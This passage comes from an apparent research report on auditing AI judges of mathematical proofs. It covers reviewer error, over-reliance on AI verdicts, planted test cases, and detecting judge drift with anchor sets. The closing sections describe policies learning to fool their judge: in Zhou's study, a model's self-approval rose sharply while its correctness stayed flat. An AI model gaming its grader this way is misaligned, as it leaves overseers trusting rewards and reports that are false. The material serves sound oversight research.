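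Some of the samples were also smaller than the rules required. In five of the 18 accepted batches, people checked only 22 to 27 proofs. The agreement rates seem to be based on even fewer proofs, between 15 and 28 per batch, perhaps because people also checked some proofs on which the judges had disagreed. In the smallest of these samples, 14 of 15 verdicts matched, which supports a lower limit of about 76% for the agreement rate.

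A high average can also hide poor labels for one kind of proof. One accepted batch consisted of olympiad proofs that GPT-5-mini had rephrased. Its audit compared 22 of the judges' verdicts with people's. They agreed on all 21 positive cases and disagreed on the only negative one. The training set still contains 75 proofs from this batch that the judges labelled incorrect, and the audit gives no support for those labels. Auditing separate samples of accepted and rejected proofs, as described earlier, would have avoided this.

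The audit took under 100 hours of human work, compared with an estimated 1,200 hours to label everything by hand. It saved most of the work even if we count only the 15,076 of 20,904 training examples that needed labels from the judges. Most of the rest were reference solutions, marked student work or deliberately worthless answers. Labelling the 15,076 by hand would take about 750 hours at the rate Yang and colleagues assumed, 50 hours per thousand proofs, or nearly 1,600 hours at the rate they measured on another set, about 104 hours per thousand.

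The resulting graders were better than the models they started from, but still lenient. On 238 proofs that people had labelled twice, the largest grader was right 82.4% of the time, up from 72.5% before training. The smallest rejected only about 57% of the faulty proofs, up from 44%, so using it to provide rewards would be risky. Unlike the training set, this test set included proofs on which the judges had disagreed.

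Yang and colleagues also compared their smallest grader with OPC-R1-8B, which another group had trained from the same base model on about 3,000 proofs labelled entirely by people. OPC-R1-8B scored higher on its own project's test set (82.0% to 75.7%) and lower on Yang and colleagues' set (64.6% to 76.8%). Each grader did better on the proofs most like its training data, so the comparison doesn't show whether a few thousand human labels train a better grader than 20,000 audited ones.

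### Filtering proofs before experts read them

Some proofs, such as claimed solutions to open problems, need an expert's approval however good the grader is. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents OSVerify, a filter for such proofs. It rejects those that look wrong, and experts read the rest.

If this kind of filter passes an invalid proof, it wastes some of an expert's time, but if it rejects a valid one, a rare discovery may be lost. Nie and colleagues therefore limit the share of valid proofs that the filter may reject, for instance to 5%, and then reject as many invalid ones as they can within that limit. The same threshold could be harmful in a judge used for training, because each invalid proof that passed would earn a reward.

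One proof filter separates finding errors from checking them, as Shao and colleagues do. One model splits the proof into progressively smaller parts and looks for errors in each, with the whole proof as context. A second model checks each suspected error 16 times, each time classifying it as imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof. The proof's score is the highest share of "serious" verdicts that any one error receives, and the filter rejects the proof if this score reaches a threshold. Checking a specific error seems easier than judging a whole proof. On research-level problems, the same model's AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.90 when it was given a specific error to check.

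Let p be the share of proofs that are valid, f the share of valid proofs that the filter rejects, and t the share of invalid proofs that it rejects. For each valid proof that gets through, experts have to read an average of

1 + (1 − p)(1 − t) / (p(1 − f))

proofs. The 1 is the valid proof itself, and the rest is the number of invalid proofs that come with it. Suppose 5% of proofs are valid and the filter wrongly rejects 5% of those. Without a filter, experts would read 20 proofs for each valid one. The table applies the formula to the rejection rates that Nie and colleagues measured with the model gpt-oss-120b. Their baseline is a vote among 16 verdicts on the whole proof.

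| Method | Putnam problems | Research problems |
|---|---|---|
| Vote among 16 verdicts | 13.3 reviews | 13.8 reviews |
| OSVerify | 6.9 reviews | 9.4 reviews |
| OSVerify with a trained error-checker | 3.1 reviews | 8.5 reviews |

On average across the benchmarks, OSVerify sent experts 46% fewer invalid proofs than voting did. Training the error-checker increased the reduction to 57%, though the gain was much smaller on the research problems. The Putnam results may overstate how well the filter works. The valid Putnam proofs were official solutions and the invalid ones came from AI models, so differences in writing style could have helped the filter.

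Nie and colleagues also chose the rejection thresholds on the same proofs they used to measure performance, which makes the main results somewhat optimistic. In real use, a team has to set the threshold in advance. To show with 95% confidence that a filter rejects fewer than 5% of valid proofs, the team would need to test it on about 59 valid proofs and find that it rejects none. If only 5% of new proofs are valid, experts would have to read nearly 1,200 to find that many. Using published proofs would take less expert time, but the filter might treat them differently from proofs written by the policy.

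The filter has also helped people find errors that others had overlooked. Nie and colleagues ran it, with stronger models, on 11 OpenAI preprints that each claimed to solve a central problem in some area of mathematics. It found nontrivial mistakes in all 11, which experts confirmed. The preprints' main conclusions still held after corrections.

### Taking the labels from a formal proof checker

*LeanPRM* uses no human labelling. Its step labels come from Lean, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. A language model writes each step of a proof in both ordinary prose and Lean's language, without seeing whether the formal version works. Lean then checks the steps in order. The method labels every step before the first failure correct and labels the failing step and all later steps incorrect, even if a later step is sound by itself.

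A formal step can fail because of a typing mistake or a misused command even when the mathematics is correct. A second model therefore uses Lean's error message to determine whether the fault is mathematical, and tries once to repair a purely formal mistake. It also checks that the prose and the formal proof express the same mathematics. This process produced 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labelled steps.

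Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues audited the labels with another AI judge, Claude Opus 5. In a first audit, it disputed only one of 52 proofs labelled correct, but it found no error in 20 of 47 labelled incorrect. Many of those 20 had failed for formal reasons, so the group removed four categories of formal failure. Even so, in the two largest categories of mathematical error, the judge considered 26 of 60 supposedly faulty steps sound. If the judge was right, the data contains few false passes but many false fails. But other Claude models wrote the proofs, so the judge may share some of their blind spots, and nobody has measured how often people would agree with it.

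Despite these errors, the labels were useful for training. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained one small grader on them and another on PRM800K, using the same base model and number of updates. On two sets of proofs graded by people, the grader trained on the new labels scored 72.8% and 66.4%, while the one trained on PRM800K scored 63.1% and 57.0%. These scores average the accuracy on sound proofs with the accuracy on faulty ones. On the second set, the grader trained on PRM800K accepted about 79% of the proofs, though only 30% were fully correct. But PRM800K contains solutions to problems with short answers, not proofs, so part of the difference may come from the type of example rather than the source of the labels.

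The grader trained on PRM800K scored higher on ProcessBench, 83.0 to 74.9. ProcessBench contains short solutions like those in PRM800K, which probably helped. Also, a missing justification is an error in ProcessBench only if the solution is invalid without it, whereas a step in *LeanPRM* can fail even if it is true, because it is poorly justified. How much a writer may leave out is a human convention that differs between textbooks and research articles, and Lean can't be used to determine which convention a judge should follow.

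Lean checks whether a step is correct, but people also consider the reason given before endorsing it. For example, Lean can confirm by direct calculation that 16/64 = 1/4, even if the accompanying prose reaches that result by cancelling the sixes. Only the second model, which checks whether the prose and the formal step state the same mathematics, could then stop the step from being labelled correct. It might accept the step, because both versions state that 16/64 equals 1/4. To find out how often steps with invalid reasons are labelled correct, people would have to read a random sample of the steps that Lean accepted and judge the written reasons.

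## Do people correct the judge on the cases sent to them?

Sending a doubtful case to a person helps only if that person is right more often than the judge on such cases. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind with fact-checking. People and an AI each assessed 1,918 sentences from the Gemini chatbot's answers. The sentences made factual claims, so the results don't apply directly to reasoning steps.

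The AI was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained for fact-checking. It searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that reached that verdict. The reviewers were online workers with no particular skill in fact-checking. The researchers treated the majority verdict of three other people, who had trained for the task, as the correct answer.

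The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. A single reviewer judged 75.1% correctly on average, and a majority vote of reviewers 80.6% (the paper's appendix gives 84.7%). But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the reviewers' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Using the reviewers' verdicts on those 280 and the AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

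That is a gain of about 30 sentences. The AI had made about 236 errors, 111 of them in the 280 sentences sent to reviewers, so the reviewers removed roughly a quarter of the errors they could have corrected. Even perfect reviewers would have raised overall accuracy to only 93.5%, because the other 125 errors were in sentences they never saw. Jain and colleagues also chose the threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the result, which slightly inflates the gain.

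### Showing reviewers the AI's work

Reviewers might do better if they could see what the AI had found. In a second round, the researchers divided new sessions among ten separate groups of about 72 people. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output. The table gives the average accuracy of individual reviewers on the 280 low-confidence sentences.

| What reviewers saw | All 280 | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
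|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The above, plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Two outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row. The other five groups saw different combinations of reasoning, verdict and confidence, and none was clearly more accurate overall than the unaided group.

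Quotations without a verdict were the only help that clearly raised reviewers' accuracy. They helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, reviewers did much worse than they would have alone. Jain and colleagues call this over-reliance, and it also appeared when reviewers saw the verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning. With the verdict alone, accuracy on the AI's errors also fell, but the drop was small enough that it could be due to chance.

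Reviewers over-relied on the AI despite warnings and financial incentives. Every group that saw AI output also saw repeated warnings that it could be misleading. In a separate test, reviewers could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their verdicts right, but they over-relied on the AI's reasoning and verdict as much as before. Reviewers who saw any kind of AI output also took longer per sentence than those who saw none.

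The researchers then collected enough additional verdicts from reviewers who saw the quotations to take majority votes. The majority verdicts were right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences and raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. Some of the gain over 89.3% may have come from practice, because people who had taken part before could join this round.

A later round supports that explanation. By then the same pool of workers had more experience, and a single unaided reviewer judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1%. Routing the 280 sentences to these reviewers gave an overall accuracy of 90.3% without help and 90.5% with quotations, a negligible difference. Seeing the full output, with verdict and confidence, now lowered single reviewers' accuracy on the 280 from 74.1% to 70.0%. A team that has tested a review screen on beginners should therefore test it again once those reviewers have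 more experience.

### From facts to proofs

Quotations have a rough equivalent in mathematics. The reviewer could see the exact wording of a theorem that a step cites, or a computer algebra program's output for a calculation. For the cancelled sixes, a useful example to show is 26/63, where the same method gives a wrong answer. In the DeepMind study, a program checked that each quotation appeared in the search results, so reviewers could rely on the wording even when the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Evidence about a step needs a similar check, because a model can misquote a theorem.

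Many steps have no such evidence, though. Checking whether a conclusion follows from the lines before it means judging reasoning, and an AI's objection to the step is more reasoning with an implied verdict. That combination misled the fact-checkers. But a specific objection gives the reviewer less to search through. Nie and colleagues found that a model judged a named error much more reliably than a whole proof, but they didn't test this on people.

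The studies of people grading proofs with AI help are less controlled. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), human judges marked AI-written proofs as correct or incorrect. After several hundred proofs, the researchers began showing them summaries of possible issues by the model o4-mini. How often the judges agreed with o4-mini's own verdicts didn't change significantly, which suggests they weren't simply deferring to it. But the proofs and the judges' experience may have changed between the two periods, and a stable rate of agreement doesn't show whether the summaries made the judges more accurate.

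*Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger effort, with 228 submissions and 4,802 pages of number theory proofs. Mathematicians evaluated the proofs and most of the code in full, but they also read AI summaries and paid special attention to the issues flagged there. The researchers then used the mathematicians' verdicts to test AI graders. When the AI graders had summaries too, their agreement with the mathematicians rose from 54.2% to 63.3% on code but fell from 66.2% to 63.3% on written proofs.

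The rise on code is hard to interpret because the experts and the AI graders had read summaries produced in the same way, though by different models. If both summaries contained the same false alarm, the expert and the grader could agree on a wrong verdict. A second set of experts who hadn't seen any summaries could have shown how much of the agreement came from such shared errors.

### When the reviewer is wrong

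Human reviewers also make mistakes, and in an audit of a good judge, their mistakes can outnumber the judge's. The report so far has assumed that the human grade is correct whenever the two grades differ.

Let j be the judge's error rate and h the reviewers', with each grade either pass or fail. If their errors are independent, they disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

disagreement = h(1 − j) + j(1 − h).

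If reviewers have an error rate of h = 5% and the judge has an error rate of j = 2%, they disagree on 4.9% + 1.9% = 6.8% of cases. The reviewers are wrong in 72% of those disagreements, and a team that trusts them completely will estimate the judge's error rate at more than three times its true value.

This changes the result of the earlier audit of 950 steps, drawn at random from the 95,000 that the judge didn't escalate. The judge had misgraded 19 of the 950. Reviewers with a 5% error rate would disagree with it on about 65, and only 18 of those would be the judge's mistakes. If the team counted every disagreement as a mistake by the judge, it would estimate about 6,460 wrong grades in the 95,000 instead of 1,900. If it replaced the judge's grades with the reviewers', the error rate in the sample would rise from 2% to 5%.

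The same reviewers would reduce the judge's errors on the 5,000 escalated steps from 1,500 to 250. They would correct 1,425 of its wrong grades and wrongly change 175 of its 3,500 right ones. A single reviewer can therefore be accurate enough to correct escalated cases but too unreliable to measure the judge on the rest.

If the team knows h, it can solve the formula for the judge's error rate:

j = (disagreement − h)/(1 − 2h).

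With the reviewers' true error rate, h, of 5%, this gives 2% again. But if the team believes h is 4%, it gets 3.0%, and if it believes h is 6%, it gets 0.9%. The correction therefore needs an accurate estimate of h, and it also fails if the two sets of errors aren't independent.

For research-level proofs, a 5% error rate for human graders is probably too low. *IMProofBench* (2025) had several graders independently assess AI solutions to 43 questions. They agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the solution contained incorrect logic. If all the disagreement about logic came from independent mistakes at the same rate, each grader would be wrong about 21% of the time, but some of it probably reflected different standards.

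In some cases, an AI judge may agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. For graph theory proofs, *GTBench* (2026) reports kappas between 0.48 and 0.77 for pairs of experts, and between 0.48 and 0.64 for an expert and the AI judge. At that level of agreement, it is hard to tell from a disagreement whether the expert or the judge was wrong. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) also suggests that its automatic proof grader may notice details that human graders overlook.

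### Blind grading and second readers

Over-reliance hides disagreement, so it shifts the figures in the opposite direction from reviewer error. Suppose the reviewers with the 5% error rate can see the judge's grade and half the time accept it without reading the step. Disagreement falls from 6.8% to 3.4%, although neither the judge nor the reviewers have improved.

This is another reason for auditors to grade a step before they see the judge's grade. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which asking people for an initial decision before showing them the AI's advice reduced over-reliance. Hiding the judge's grade matters most where its acceptances are rarely right. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-5 graded 48 proofs of two hard olympiad problems. All 48 had critical errors, but GPT-5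 accepted seven, so reviewers who deferred to its acceptances would have been wrong on all seven.

Escalated cases allow more flexibility because the goal is to get the grade right. A reviewer could grade the step unaided, then look at any evidence the judge found and decide whether to change the grade. Keeping both grades would show how often the evidence corrected a mistake and how often it introduced one. Mixing escalated and randomly chosen cases in one queue without labels also helps, because a reviewer who knows a case was escalated may expect a fault.

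Blind grading keeps the reviewers' errors separate from the judge's but doesn't reduce them. To reduce them, a team can have two people grade each case independently and send the cases they disagree on to a third. If each reviewer is wrong 5% of the time, the first two disagree on 9.5% of cases, and the final error rate is about 0.7%. This takes about 2.1 readings per case. In the example, measured disagreement with the judge would fall from 6.8% to 2.7%, close to the judge's true error rate of 2%.

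Those figures apply only if reviewers make mistakes independently. If there are some cases that every reviewer gets wrong, say 2.5% of the total, adding a second and third reviewer can't bring the error rate below 2.5%.

To save work, a second reader can review only the steps where the first reviewer and the judge disagree. For 1,000 random steps, that means about 68 extra readings instead of 1,000, but it misses errors that the judge and the reviewer share. These affect only about one step in 1,000 if their mistakes are independent, but many more if both miss the same kinds of fault. The second reader should therefore also get a random sample of the cases where they agreed, without being told which cases those are.

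In June 2026, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues recruited 30 experts to referee 39 AI solutions to research problems (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). Two or three experts graded each solution without knowing which system had written it. They could ask each other to clarify the mathematics but had to reach their own verdicts, and an editorial board then settled on one verdict per solution. The referees often found that a solution covered routine parts in great detail but passed quickly over the hardest step, or cited a paper that didn't contain the claimed result. A reviewer with little time should probably check the hardest step and the citations first.

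Adjudication also shows why graders disagreed. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), graduate and undergraduate assistants agreed on the quality of 86.7% of the solutions, and when they disagreed, it was often because one of them had missed an error. When they disagreed with the AI, it had often found a real mistake but penalised it more heavily than the assistants did, or had marked students down for omitting steps the course let them skip. More careful reading would resolve many of the disagreements between assistants, but the rubric needs to be clearer to resolve those with the AI.

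Comparisons between AI judges and people also depend on whether the people resolved their disagreements first. In *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026), two experts graded 65 answers independently and then resolved every disagreement. The best AI graders correlated with the resolved grades at least as well as the experts' independent grades had correlated with each other. Resolved grades contain fewer slips than one expert's first attempt, so they are easier to match, and this result doesn't mean that the AI graders matched the experts.

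### Faults that reviewers rarely see

Most steps that a good judge accepts are sound, so a reviewer who audits them may read hundreds before reaching a bad one. Psychologists have studied this problem in visual search, where people look for a particular object in a picture. When the object appears in 10% of pictures or fewer, untrained people can miss it 40% of the time or more, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. In airport and cancer screening, targets appear at rates well below 1%, as Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*.

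Reading a proof is different from searching a picture, so proof reviewers may miss more or fewer faults than this. But a 40% miss rate would seriously distort an audit. If all 19 of the judge's errors in the sample of 950 were false passes, reviewers who missed 40% of them and raised no false alarms would find only 11 and put the error rate at 1.2% instead of 2%. Carelessly accepting wrong verdicts lowers the measured error rate and mistakenly objecting to correct ones raises it, so the total number of disagreements can look reasonable even when reviewers make many mistakes of both kinds.

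Lapses in attention seem to be a large part of the problem. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tracked how often 60 people's minds wandered as they searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. Fatigue is a separate factor that could add to the problem in long sessions.

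Making people slow down doesn't reliably help. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several remedies that failed in earlier experiments, including a forced delay before answering and live feedback on which parts of the picture a person hadn't looked at. The evidence on having two people search is mixed. If both expect nearly everything to be fine, they may well miss the same faults.

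Planting known targets has worked better. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. Some students also got 50 extra displays, scattered among the others, that always contained a T, and saw the answer after each one. They found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays without raising more false alarms. Another group got the extra displays in a single block, half of them with a T, and improved about as much. Earlier experiments with such blocks had produced more false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

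When students had to look for both a T and an O, the planted displays helped most with whichever letter they contained more often. Further tests suggested that the displays worked mainly by making that letter seem more common. In an audit of reasoning, planting only cancelled digits would therefore probably help reviewers spot cancelled digits but might do little to help them spot a misused theorem. The planted steps should be written in the policy's current style and cover many kinds of fault, including recent ones that the judge has missed.

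Planted cases can also measure how often reviewers make mistakes. Airports in many countries insert fictitious images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, and screeners who fall below a required monthly score have to retrain. An audit team could similarly plant reasoning steps among the real cases and use the results in the correction formula above. It would need sound steps as well as faulty ones, because reviewers may miss faults and reject sound steps at different rates. A small set gives only a rough estimate. If reviewers miss 12 of 100 planted faults, their true miss rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 20%. Planted cases, like other deliberately chosen cases, don't belong in the estimate of the judge's error rate.

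### Whose endorsement counts

Calling a reviewer wrong seems to require a standard independent of the reviewer. In fact-checking, the facts are that standard. But a judge of reasoning has to predict human endorsement, and Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition more accurate than AI on questions of human preference. If that applied to every individual verdict, a tired reviewer who passed the cancelled sixes would be right.

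Human endorsement, as defined at the start, means endorsement by informed people, and a tired reviewer who has overlooked something in a step isn't informed about that step. The standard the reviewer missed has two natural definitions. One is the majority verdict of several informed people who grade independently. The other is the reflective verdict, the one a person would keep after taking enough time and considering the best objections.

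A majority vote is easy to take and cancels out individual slips. The DeepMind study used one for its correct answers. But a majority can outvote the only person who knows the subject. In *IMProofBench*, some second reviewers failed a solution because they didn't know that a result it cited existed and applied. Two such reviewers would outvote a specialist, although a minute with the reference would probably change their minds. Reflection works better in this case and also exposes faults that everyone missed on a first reading.

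It is hard to decide what reviewers should reflect on, because a judge that supplies the objections can influence the standard used to test it. Fact-checkers who read the AI's reasoning and verdict gave up many correct verdicts they would have reached alone, and they might have called that reconsidering. It is safer to collect independent verdicts first, then let the reviewers exchange reasons with each other and look at evidence they can check, such as a counterexample. A change of mind counts as correcting a slip if the reviewer can point to what they had missed.

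Some disagreements survive reflection because they concern the standard itself. In *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), the two authors regraded ten chat-based exams without seeing the AI's grades. They differed partly because one averaged the marks for each portion, while the written policy was to go by the weakest portion. Neither rereading the exams nor a vote between two people would settle that, so someone with authority over the standard has to choose. To settle one such question for proofs, Abouzaid and colleagues gave referees a working rule that an error was minor if the referee was so confident a knowledgeable mathematician could fix it that nobody would need to check the correction.

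*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) recommends treating AI grades only as descriptive aids where human markers agree poorly. An audit can keep the unsettled cases separate. Suppose that, of the 65 disagreements in the sample of 950, adjudication finds 18 mistakes by the judge, 40 by reviewers, and 7 cases on which informed people still differ. The team could report an error rate for the judge between 1.9% and 2.6%, depending on how many of those seven it counts as errors, and use the seven cases to improve the rubric.

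## How can drift between the judge and human standards be detected?

If reviewers disagreed with the judge on 5% of randomly audited steps in spring and 10% in summer, the increase could have three causes. The judge may have changed, because the team rewrote its prompt or a supplier replaced the model behind it. The cases may have changed, because the policy now writes different solutions, perhaps having learned which ones the judge scores highly. Or the human standard may have changed, because reviewers now expect more justification for a step.

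The team needs to know what caused the drift, because the repair depends on the cause. The team might go back to the old judge, retrain the judge on the policy's new outputs, or rewrite the rubric and relabel old cases.

A random audit of fresh cases can detect drift from all three causes but can't tell them apart. Having the current judge regrade an anchor set, whose cases and human labels are both frozen, isolates changes in the judge. To isolate changes in human standards, people can relabel old cases without seeing the old labels or knowing which cases are old.

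| Cause of drift | Judge regrades the anchor set | People audit fresh random cases | People blindly relabel old cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge changed | Result moves | Result moves | No change |
| The cases changed | No change | Result moves | No change |
| The human standard changed | No change | Result moves | Result moves |

If the audit results change and the results of the other two tests don't, a change in the cases is the likely cause. Two causes can act at once, so a team should run all three tests before choosing a repair.

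### How soon an audit would notice

A weekly audit needs a control limit, a rate of disagreement high enough to trigger an investigation. A common choice is three standard errors above the usual rate. If the usual rate is 5% and reviewers check 300 steps a week, the standard error is 1.26 percentage points, so the limit is 8.8%, and 27 disagreements would exceed it. The usual rate includes the reviewers' own mistakes, but these don't distort the comparison as long as their rate stays constant.

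The table shows what happens if disagreement doubles to 10% and stays there.

| Steps audited per week | Disagreements needed for an alarm | Chance of a false alarm in a normal week | Chance of an alarm in a week at 10% | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8 | 0.3% | 12% | 8 weeks |
| 300 | 27 | 0.3% | 75% | 1.3 weeks |

The audit of 300 detects the change in about three weeks out of four, and the audit of 50 in about one out of eight. If a training run lasts two weeks, the audit of 50 has a 77% chance of raising no alarm before the run ends. Smaller changes are hard to detect even with 300 checks. If disagreement rises only to 7%, the larger audit raises an alarm in about one week out of nine.

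A team that can make only 50 checks a week is more likely to detect a change if it pools them. Four weeks of checks after the change, analyzed as one sample of 200, raise an alarm about 54% of the time, compared with 41% for four separate weekly audits. Pooling helps because several slightly high weekly results together are evidence of a change, even when none crosses the limit alone.

### Regrading an anchor set

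*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) turns this idea of accumulating evidence into an anchor test for changes in the judge. It considers a company that uses an AI judge to monitor a product. When the scores fall, either the product has got worse or the judge has become stricter, perhaps because its supplier updated it without notice. The judge in the paper scores whole answers and summaries, but the test would work the same way for individual reasoning steps.

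Before monitoring starts, the team sets aside a collection of cases with human labels and never uses them to calibrate anything else. It then mixes them into the judge's work at a steady rate, for example one anchor after every five live cases. For each regraded anchor, Li calculates

g = (judge's score − human score + 1)/2,

with both scores between 0 and 1. A value of 0.5 means that the judge and the human label agree. The average g of the original judge over the whole anchor set, g₀, is the baseline. The judge doesn't have to agree with people at the start, because the test looks only for a change in the gap.

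The evidence is measured by an e-process, which is the running wealth of an imaginary gambler like the one in the discussion of stopping an audit early. The gambler starts with £1 and bets that the judge has become more lenient. Each regraded anchor multiplies the money by

1 + λ(g − g₀),

where λ is the size of the bet. Li's method chooses λ from earlier results, but the example below keeps it at 1. Suppose the original judge agrees with the label on 90% of anchors, with 6% false passes and 4% false fails, which gives g₀ = 0.51.

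| Judge's grade on the anchor | Money multiplied by | How often, if the judge is unchanged | How often, if the judge has become lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the label | 0.99 | 90% | 82% |
| False pass | 1.49 | 6% | 16% |
| False fail | 0.49 | 4% | 2% |

With an unchanged judge, the average multiplier is 0.90 × 0.99 + 0.06 × 1.49 + 0.04 × 0.49 = 1. The bets are therefore fair, and the gambler's chance of ever reaching £20 is at most one in 20, as in the earlier example. With the lenient judge, the money typically grows by about 4% per anchor and reaches £20 after roughly 73 anchors, or 365 live cases.

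A second gambler bets that the judge has become stricter. With two gamblers, the chance that either one ever raises a false alarm is at most 10%. A judge that scores five qualities needs ten gamblers, and each must reach £100 to keep the same 10% limit. The guarantee assumes that an unchanged judge would repeat its original grades. If the grades vary at random between runs, the recorded baseline is slightly off, and a gambler could eventually profit from that error.

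Li's test can miss a serious change because it tracks the average gap between the judge's grades and human grades, where false passes and false fails offset each other. If the judge's false passes rose from 6% to 11% and its false fails from 4% to 9%, the average would stay at 0.51 while disagreement doubled from 10% to 20%. For pass-or-fail grades, running a separate betting test for each type of error would be safer.

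#### Results with real changes to a judge

In the experiments, each run had 1,200 live items, and the judge changed after the 300th. For one change, Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored most qualities 0.02 to 0.07 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Whether the test detected the change depended heavily on the number of anchors and how often the judge regraded them.

| Anchors in the set | One regraded every | Regrades after the change | Detected, chatbot answers | Detected, summaries |
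|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 items | 45 | 7% | 7% |
| 150 | 8 items | about 112 | 62% | 38% |
| 200 | 5 items | 180 | 100% | 83% |

People label each anchor only once, so having the judge regrade the anchors takes more computing time but no more human work. A team that suspects a change can also have the judge regrade the whole set immediately.

Li compared the e-process with a rolling test at the 5% level, repeated after every new observation, which the paper describes as standard industry practice. On chatbot answers, the rolling test raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing changed, while the e-process did so in 3%.

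The second real change was a stricter prompt, which lowered most scores and made the product appear to get worse. A separate e-process monitored the live scores for falls, and Li combined the two tests with a simple rule. If the anchor test raises an alarm before the live test, or within a set number of items after it, the rule attributes the change to the judge. Otherwise, it attributes the change to the product. With a window of 300 items, the rule correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and in all 120 on summaries.

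The anchor test has to be fast for this to work. In a simulation with a larger drop in scores and a window of 50 items, the rule never wrongly identified the product as the cause on chatbot answers when there were 200 anchors and one regrade every five items. With 50 anchors and one regrade every 20 items, it made this error in 98 of 120 runs, because the live test raised an alarm long before the anchor test did.

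The rule can miss a serious problem when the judge is used in training. The live test checks only for falling scores, but a policy that learns to fool the judge makes scores rise. The anchors don't change, so the rule would indicate no drift. People would discover the problem only by reading fresh cases.

### What a new version of the judge can get wrong

A team that chooses when to replace its judge can test the new version first. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had the older and newer models in three pairs of open models score the same machine-learning research proposals. The newer model gave higher average scores in two of the three pairs, although many developers assume that newer judges are stricter.

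The average score often failed to show what had changed. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave a single score to 93% of the proposals, and 59% of the proposals in its top 30% had not been in its predecessor's. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, so someone skimming them could easily have missed the problem. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, and these changes largely cancelled out in the average.

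Zhang and Yang separate three kinds of failure, each with its own remedy:

- If all scores move up or down together, the team can recalibrate them.
- If some cases change places in the ranking, no recalibration can restore the order, so the team has to regrade them or keep the old judge.
- If the scores bunch together and no longer separate good work from bad, the team shouldn't use the new judge.

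One proposal is to audit about 200 judge calls on anchors to tell these failures apart. A pass-or-fail judge can fail in similar ways. It might pass 90% of steps both before and after an update but reject a different 10%, so a team should compare grades step by step instead of relying on the pass rate.

An alarm from an anchor test means that the judge has changed, but the change may be an improvement. The new Qwen and Gemma versions, for example, separated sound anchor proposals from flawed ones more clearly than their predecessors did. After an alarm, the team has to check the judge against the human labels to see whether it has moved closer to them or further away.

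The choice of anchors affects the size of the measured change. Gemma 4 was stricter by 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors but only 0.11 on the wider pool, where the difference could have been due to chance. In a later test of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the anchors understated the difference. The two versions' scores fell on opposite sides of the acceptance threshold for 12.5% of anchors but 33% of the pool.

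### When the judge stays the same but the cases change

*PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) studied drift with a fixed judge model. The judge scored turns from online shopping conversations for bias, toxicity and personalisation, and the system regularly rewrote the judge's prompt to fit recent human scores. After the 214th of 500 turns, the researchers abruptly changed the mix of good and bad conversations.

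Prompts that had adapted well to the old mix often did badly on the new one. In one set of runs with GPT-5.4-nano, a version of the system that rewrote only the scoring rubric had 58% lower error than the original prompt before the change, but 12% higher error just after it. By the end, after more human scores and two more scheduled rewrites, its error was 25% lower than the original prompt's. All twelve versions in the experiment recovered an advantage over the original prompt, but most didn't perform as well as they had before the change.

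Rewriting the prompt when recent errors rose usually worked better than following a schedule. The most responsive rule used the last 20 human scores and reduced the average error from 0.53 to 0.47 points on a five-point scale. But Kleinkop and colleagues gave the system an accurate human score immediately after every turn. A team that audits 5% of cases would need 400 cases to collect 20 scores, and the policy might change again before then.

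In training, unlike in that experiment, the mix of conversations depends on the judge's grades, because the policy learns to produce whatever the judge passes. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a model answer school mathematics problems and judge its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Zhou then trained the model by rewarding the answers it had accepted. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%.

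To rule out a change in the judge, Zhou froze the original version and had it grade wrong answers from before and after training. The share of wrong answers the judge accepted rose from 65% to 89% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 44% to 93% for the 8-billion-parameter model. Regrading an anchor set with that frozen judge would have shown no change. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, the gap between pass rate and accuracy hardly changed.

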